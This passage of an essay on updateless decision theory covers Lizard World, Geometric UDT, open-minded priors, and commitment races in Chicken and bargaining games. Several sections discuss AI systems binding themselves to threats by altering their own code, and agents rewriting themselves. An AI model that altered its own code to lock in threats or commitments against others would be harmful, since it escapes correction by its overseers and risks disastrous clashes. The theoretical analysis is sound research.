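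The alternative is to leave UDT alone and restrict the prior. Demski calls this Learning-UDT. For every stage, there must be a time after which all Ada's decisions are best according to both her original prior and the beliefs she would have at that stage if she updated on everything she saw. A prior that includes lizards whose reward depends forever on what she does on Earth would violate this, unless the reward was too small or too unlikely to affect her choices.

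The critic objects that there may be no real limit on such links between possible worlds, in which case the restriction merely requires agents to be deluded. Demski grants for the sake of argument that nothing in reality rules out Lizard World, but compares the restriction to an assumption in theories of learning that the environment contains no deadly traps. We don't believe the real world is free of such traps, but an agent can't rationally explore if any experiment might kill it. An agent with limited computing power can also believe in only finitely many specific links at a time, which might provide a limit without any extra assumption. Demski leaves open whether a prior can be broad enough to learn from and still meet the condition.

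This comparison explains why theorists might adopt the restriction but doesn't show that an agent should believe it. A person who assumes there are no traps can still die in one, but Ada loses nothing on Earth by wrongly ruling out the lizards. The loss occurs only in a world she knows she isn't in, and updateless and updating agents disagree about whether such a loss counts.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

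*Geometric UDT* (2025) develops Demski's sketch of a bargain between heads and tails into a general proposal, using the example of a superintelligent AI system. Its designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and they think each equally likely. The system will find out which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if humans value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

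If only the real world matters, a UDT system will make whatever humans turn out to value, because that policy is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies.

But values can extend to other possible worlds. People who love puppies might also care about how many puppies the system would have made if humans had valued rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses about values "nosy neighbors", a name coined by another researcher. They are hard to rule out, because someone in one world could simulate another in detail, or could care about purely mathematical structures, some of which describe other worlds. If people care about both worlds equally, the scores become:

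| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT system now makes rainbows even after discovering that humans value puppies.

Demski's remedy is to let the two hypotheses bargain, with a fallback. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains over this fallback:

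```
maximize  Π [ E(U | H, π) − E(U | H, fallback) ]      (one factor for each hypothesis H)
```

A reader noticed that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the rule must consider only policies that score at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis. In the example, any change that scores higher if humans value puppies scores lower if they value rainbows. The system therefore stays with the fallback and makes what humans value.

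This rule would protect Ada too. Burning $100 leaves her worse off if she is on Earth, and nothing she does in Lizard World can make up for it, so she keeps the money. But her decision about the predictor's coin now depends on how she divides her prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves her worse off under tails, so she refuses. If "the predictor tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying raises her expected wealth under it by $4,950, so she pays. Demski suggests weighting each factor by the hypothesis's probability to make the division matter less, but this doesn't help here, because the rule still excludes any policy that causes a loss under tails.

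If one hypothesis about values is the exact negative of another, no policy can improve on the fallback under both. The agent can at best leave both scores unchanged, and those zero gains make the whole product zero. It then has no reason to prefer even a change that is better under every other hypothesis. Opposite hypotheses could protect an ordinary UDT agent by cancelling out, but they prevent this agent from improving on the fallback. In a very broad prior every hypothesis might have an opposite, in which case this agent might as well update. Demski suggests requiring agreement only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, though someone would have to choose the coalition.

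One reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the example. The reader argued that if people care equally about both worlds whatever they value, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that people have true values, even if they can't yet state them, and that filling the universe with rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if they really valued puppies. Demski also said that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they turn out to be, but the table doesn't quite support this. If humans value rainbows and care about both worlds, always making rainbows scores 200 and the bargain scores 100. The bargain scores 5 points less on average but never scores zero. That seems a good trade to someone who thinks one set of values is the true one, but someone who fully trusts the 50/50 prior has no reason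 to make it.

### Revising the prior

If a reasonable prior would solve the problem, as Dai hopes, how could an agent come to have one? In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent who thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. If she is open-minded, she replaces her prior with the one she now thinks she should have had at the start, then follows whichever policy still available to her is best by that prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the broader aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

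The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, illustrates the idea. Alice plays against a predictor, who works out how she will respond and then moves first. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is never to swerve, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve. But then he drives straight on, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and never swerve. If she decides that her prior should have given this a probability of *p*, never swerving has an expected value of −10*p*. Swerving when he drives on is worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 10%.

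A sane predictor can exploit this by driving on, which makes Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. A closed-minded Alice who stuck to her original policy would have made him swerve, but she would crash into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both safe from this kind of exploitation and optimal by her revised prior, and they think being optimal matters more.

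Ada can also come to consider the lizards by being open to new hypotheses. If she has never thought of them, she keeps her $100. Suppose a friend then describes Lizard World, and she decides that her prior should have given it one chance in a million. She now burns the money, although she has known all along that she lives on Earth. Under reverse Bayesianism, one popular rule for such cases, she keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same. The rule doesn't specify how much probability to give the new hypothesis, and its critics argue that even the ratios should sometimes change.

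If Ada decides on reflection that the right prior probability was one in a trillion, the lizards' reward adds only a tenth of a cent to the value of burning the money, so she keeps the money. But she can't choose the lower probability because she sees no lizards, since that would be updating on what she sees. She needs a reason that would have been just as good before she looked around, and there is no agreed theory of what counts as such a reason.

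Dai is less confident about UDT than he was. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven problems he considers unsolved, including how an agent could be updateless about logic, and says he is unsure whether UDT is on the right track. In the discussion below it, Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, argued that priors are subjective, that agents with a particular prior tend to flourish in the kinds of worlds it makes likely, and that no prior does best in every world. Dai had said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. If Kosoy is right, an Ada who gives the lizards one chance in a million may have made no mistake that reflection could correct.

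The problem can also recur at a higher level, when an agent revises its prior. A critic of Demski's essay asked why nobody would punish the agent for this, since the prior could easily include lizards who do. To get clean results, Demski was comfortable assuming that no such lizards exist, as long as the theory would still recommend fairly sane behavior if they did.

### Whether an agent would keep its rule

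An agent that can rewrite itself might abandon any of these repairs, or UDT itself. When Demski wrote about Lizard World in 2024, the claim that a UDT agent would want to keep following UDT was only a conjecture, and Demski suspected that an agent with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski et al., 2025) sketches proofs that, under certain conditions, UDT agents have no incentive to change.

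The simplest proof assumes that an agent chooses its whole policy at once and that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this proof very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

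They also prove a version for agents that choose one response at a time, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Each time the agent rewrites itself, it may change only one response. It must also rate its best later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Finally, rewriting itself to do something must be worth exactly as much as being an agent that would do it anyway. Finnveden's case of Alice and Bob choosing programs breaks this last assumption, because Alice's choice of program gave her no evidence about Bob's, while the program's own choice did.

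These results count in favour of UDT over CDT and EDT, whose followers often want to bind themselves. But a stable agent can still have a terrible prior. The lizards who reward Ada for burning money respond only to her outward behaviour, so Lizard World satisfies the assumption in the simplest proof. If Ada chooses her whole policy at once, she has no incentive to turn herself into someone who keeps the $100.

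Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent with limited computing power "terrible". A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Such an agent shouldn't be bound by whatever it would have committed to at the start. Demski and colleagues would like it to act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous.

They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The predictor has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. He lets you watch some practice tosses, then tosses it once more. After heads he asks you for $10, and after tails he gives you $100 if you would have paid after heads. If he considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, the best policy is to pay as long as those tosses make the probability of heads less than 10/11. If he instead considers what you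 would do after every series of practice tosses you might have seen, weighted by its probability, the best policy is to pay no matter what you saw. A UDT agent therefore uses the evidence from the practice tosses only when the predictor takes those tosses as given.

Demski and colleagues hope that something similar can hold for what an agent learns by thinking, but they haven't yet found conditions on its early beliefs that guarantee it. The lizards resemble the predictor who considers every series of tosses, because they care about what Ada would do on Earth even though she isn't there in their world. So even an agent that used evidence whenever its prior made doing so advantageous would burn the $100.

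## Opponents who gain by being stubborn

Nobody on Earth profits when Ada burns money for the lizards. But someone whose interests conflict with hers may profit from her skill at predicting him, even if he is too simple to predict anything about her.

The standard example is Chicken, the game of two drivers heading towards each other, here with these payoffs:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
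|---|---|---|
| **Ada swerves** | 3 each | Ada 1, other 4 |
| **Ada goes straight** | Ada 4, other 1 | 0 each |

EDT, FDT and UDT agents swerve against an exact copy of themselves and get 3 each, just as they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose a program with one instruction, "drive straight", controls the other car. Ada reads the program and sees that she will get 1 if she swerves and 0 if she drives straight, so she swerves and the program gets 4.

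Once she has read the program, her choice gives her no further evidence about what it will do. A CDT agent in her position would swerve too, so her loss doesn't come from responding to correlation. The program gains because she knows what it is. If she had known nothing about the other driver and had thought it more likely than not to swerve, she would have driven straight, and both would have got 0.

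*The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (Brams, 1983) studies a player who knows that his opponent can predict him. In Chicken he can safely drive straight, as Alice could against a sane predictor. There are 78 different games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the four outcomes. Brams finds that in six of them, including Chicken, omniscience gives the other player his best outcome and the omniscient player a worse one. Prediction helps in many other games. Someone who can foresee her opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors wins every round. According to *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), an omniscient player would also avoid the trap in which people who each try to do the best for the others leave everyone worse off.

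Unlike Brams's player, who reasons about the predictor, the program benefits by accident. Its advantage shrinks as such programs become more common, because they crash into each other. Suppose that drivers meet at random, a share *h* of them are programs, and the rest are predictors who swerve for everyone. The predictors average 3 − 2*h* and the programs 4 − 4*h*, so the programs do better until they make up half of all drivers. If the more successful type always spreads, the population settles at that share, and everyone averages 2 instead of the 3 they would get without the programs.

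### Committing first

Anyone who expects to meet a predictor therefore has a reason to become like the program. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes where this can lead among consequentialists. He uses the word narrowly, for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and so don't care how their options came about, even if someone arranged them maliciously.

Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer change course, like the program, so his opponent swerves.

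Which agent decides "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it decides, not on clock time. If Ada works out by reasoning alone that her opponent is certain to drive straight, she is in the same position as if she had seen him throw out his steering wheel. She might therefore prefer to fix her own choice before she thinks about him at all.

Both drivers may do this and crash. Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to divide, and Alice has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution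 gives Bob $66.67 and Alice $33.33, because the most he could hope for is twice the most she could. If Alice is committed to the Nash solution and Bob to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each sees the other as the bully, though neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a crude commitment, because the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought it through. He isn't certain that the problem is big. Human commitments are seldom this firm. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he suggests this would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its own code.

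The choice between committing and waiting is itself a game of Chicken. Suppose Alice and Bob must each decide, before learning anything about the other, whether to commit to driving straight or to wait and respond to what the other has done. If both wait, they swerve and get 3 each. If only one commits, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash and get nothing. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will wait, whatever she does. Committing is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to her, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so she commits. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, he commits too, and they crash.

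Correlation can help them or make things worse. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob reasons much as she does, so that he is more than 70% likely to wait if she waits but still only 60% likely to wait if she commits. An EDT agent in her place would then wait. But if she thinks that Bob is trying to predict her and will back down if he foresees a commitment, the correlation is reversed and gives her a further reason to commit.

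Alice could also avoid learning about Bob until she has made up her mind. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that this makes it easy for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to resist such pressure. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Not looking doesn't end the race in any case, because Alice would then act on her prior, which told her to commit.

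### Refusing to give way

Throwing out the wheel only helps a driver if the other driver will swerve. Suppose Ada's policy is to swerve for anyone who swerves and to drive straight at anyone who drives straight, and her opponent can foresee this. He gets 3 if he swerves and 0 if he throws out his wheel, so he has no reason to throw it out. A UDT agent who thinks most opponents are like this adopts Ada's policy without needing to bind herself. CDT and EDT agents who haven't bound themselves swerve as soon as they see that the wheel is gone, so opponents who know this can take advantage of them.

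The policy makes money in the actual world as long as nobody tests it. In 1984 Derek Parfit described a case in which somebody does. You and another person share a desert island, and each of you can tell what the other is disposed to do. He has become someone who always carries out his threats, and he forces you to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. You free yourself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, so he has nothing to gain by making them. One day he forgets that you have changed and threatens to blow up the island unless you give him a coconut. You ignore him, and he blows you both up. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to ignore this particular threat.

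A defender of UDT would say that you took a good bet and lost, as Ada did with the coin. That seems right if memory lapses are rare. But the policy works only because the other person responds to what you would do, and it is harmful against anyone who doesn't. If he has adopted a similar policy but defines a threat slightly differently, you may both carry out your policies and end up in the fight they were meant to prevent.

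### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky proposes a less drastic defence, which is easiest to explain with a game of dividing $10. Bob proposes a split in whole dollars, and Ada accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. If Bob foresees that she will accept anything better than nothing, he offers her $1. If he foresees that she will refuse anything below $5, he offers her $5, but the same policy gets her nothing from someone who honestly believes that $4 is a fair offer.

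Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ada accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that Bob would have done better to offer an even split. If he offers $4 and hopes to keep $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, which leaves him with slightly less than $5 on average:

| Bob's offer | Chance that Ada accepts | Ada's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
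| $4 | just under 83.3% | $3.33 | just under $5 |
| $3 | just under 71.4% | $2.14 | just under $5 |
| $2 | just under 62.5% | $1.25 | just under $5 |
| $1 | just under 55.6% | $0.56 | just under $5 |

Committing early doesn't help Bob, because Ada responds to an offer of $4 in the same way no matter when he decided to make it. She also doesn't need to know whether he is trying to cheat her or has a different idea of fairness, because in both cases she usually accepts and he gains nothing by asking for more.

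The rule develops a principle from Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. You may accept a bargain you think unfair, as long as the other side also does worse than under the bargain you think fair. Suppose Ada and Bob play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and would get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds if Ada cooperates in all four, which would give her 9 and him 14. She would get 1 more by agreeing than if they both always defected, but then everyone who could read her intentions would make her the same offer. She could accept a bargain that gave her 10 and him 11, because he would get 1 less than under the fair bargain of 12 each. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

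A reader of the 2013 post suggested a less wasteful arrangement, in which each side receives what the *other* considers its fair share. If Ada thinks $5 each is fair and Bob thinks he should get $6, she gets $4, he gets $5, and they throw away a dollar. Ada does better than the $3.33 she averages by refusing at random. Another reader objected that Bob would get $5 however much he claimed, so nothing would stop him from claiming more out of spite. A small extra penalty would solve this, but the arrangement requires a game that lets the players destroy part of one share, and Ada can only accept or refuse.

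All of these defences assume that Bob responds to incentives. If he will offer $4 whatever Ada does, she averages $3.33 by following the rule, when she could have had $4 by accepting. This loss is small, and whatever Bob offers, the rule never costs her more than about 86 cents on average compared with accepting.

In Chicken, under the same rule, Ada swerves for the program slightly less than three times in four, so that driving straight earns it just under 3. She then gets about 0.75 instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving. If a crash were worth −100 to each side, she could deter a rational opponent by driving straight only about 1% of the time, because he would have so much to lose. But against an opponent who drove straight anyway, that 1% would reduce her average from 1 to about 0.03. If a crash is worth more than 3 to her opponent, Ada can't deter him at all.

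Ada also has to know roughly what Bob stands to gain. According to the 2013 post, offering someone half as much at a worse price doesn't penalize him if he can get the same offer again from someone else.

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Critics doubt that his rule settles the matter, since Bob can use the same reasoning. Bob could commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his own, in the hope that Ada will adopt his. Yudkowsky replies that he would still refuse and that this would be bad luck for the other side, but the critics point out that it would be bad luck for him too. Yudkowsky accepts that this is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have, not deriving one from first principles.

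### What an updateless agent lets itself use

In 2024 a researcher who had worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic argued that no version of UDT will solve this problem. If Ada lets her move in Chicken depend on Bob's, she never crashes, but Bob in effect chooses her move. She can prevent that by ignoring his move, but then she may crash. She faces the same trade-off with every piece of information about him, including what she could learn just by thinking about his incentives.

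If she learns everything first and then decides what to use, Bob can influence that decision whenever it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't depend on that, she has ignored the information. An agent who knew exactly what lay ahead could do better. For example, she could calculate a digit of pi, use it to answer a quiz question, and ignore it when the predictor with the $10,000 arrived. But real agents seldom know which situations they will face, or which facts will matter in them.

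Yudkowsky objected that this made updateless agents sound afraid of information. He argued that such an agent learns freely and responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Information should therefore never harm it, unless some perverse agent makes itself worse off to punish the updateless agent for learning.

The researcher agreed with this description and said the real problem is deciding in advance which facts an action should depend on. No rule settles this for every prior. Two agents with different priors can adopt policies that clash, and neither can safely use what it learns about the other to resolve the clash, because it may expect, given its prior, that doing so would invite exploitation. The researcher thinks it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems would easily avoid commitment races.

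Yudkowsky describes UDT correctly, but this doesn't protect Alice and Bob. Both could follow UDT perfectly, start out believing there is a 60% chance that the other will wait, commit, and crash. Neither is afraid to learn what the other has done, but each would drive on even after finding out that the other has committed, because its policy requires it. As with Lizard World, the mistake is in the prior, and ordinary evidence can't correct it. The agents could avoid the crash if their priors gave more weight to opponents who don't back down, or to opponents who reason as they do. Whether capable agents would have such priors is an empirical question, and neither side of the exchange had much evidence about it.

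### Opponents who would be stubborn anyway

Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore how an opponent came to be stubborn, but Ada has reason to care. Nobody would refuse to swerve for a fallen rock, because rocks don't fall in the hope that people will swerve. Some drivers are like this too. They would drive straight even if nobody ever made way for them, just as the habitual free-riders in the giving game would keep their money whatever Ada did. Swerving for them encourages nothing. Other drivers threw out their wheels only because they expected people like Ada to swerve. Her policy has these results if each kind of driver can foresee it:

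| When the other driver would go straight, Ada | Driver who responds to incentives | Driver who is stubborn anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 1 | 1 |
| Swerves just under three times in four | 3 | 0.75 |
| Never swerves | 3 | 0 |

In the lower two rows, drivers who respond to incentives swerve, so Ada gets 3. If she can tell which drivers respond to incentives, she should stand up to them and always swerve for the others. If she can't, never swerving beats always swerving only when more than a third of the drivers respond to incentives. The randomised rule beats always swerving when more than a ninth of them do.

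An exploiter may be hard to tell from a rock, because it benefits from looking like one. Bob could build a program that drives straight, put it in a car and stay at home. The program has no motives, so Ada would have to find out who built it and why. This difficulty is a reason to treat all such opponents alike and accept the small loss against those who were never going to respond.

Stubbornness can spread without anyone planning it if it raises a driver's payoff. When predictors always swerved, the crude programs multiplied until they were half of all drivers. If the predictors use the randomised rule instead, a program averages just under 3 against them and 0 against other programs. Predictors still get 3 from one another and about 0.75 from programs, so the programs do worse and die out. But any single predictor would gain 0.25 each time she met a program by always swerving and leaving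 the deterrence to others, and if all of them did this, the programs would spread again. A predictor who cares about that outcome, and who treats her own choice as evidence of what the others will do, has a reason, which a CDT agent in her place would lack, to keep to the randomised rule.
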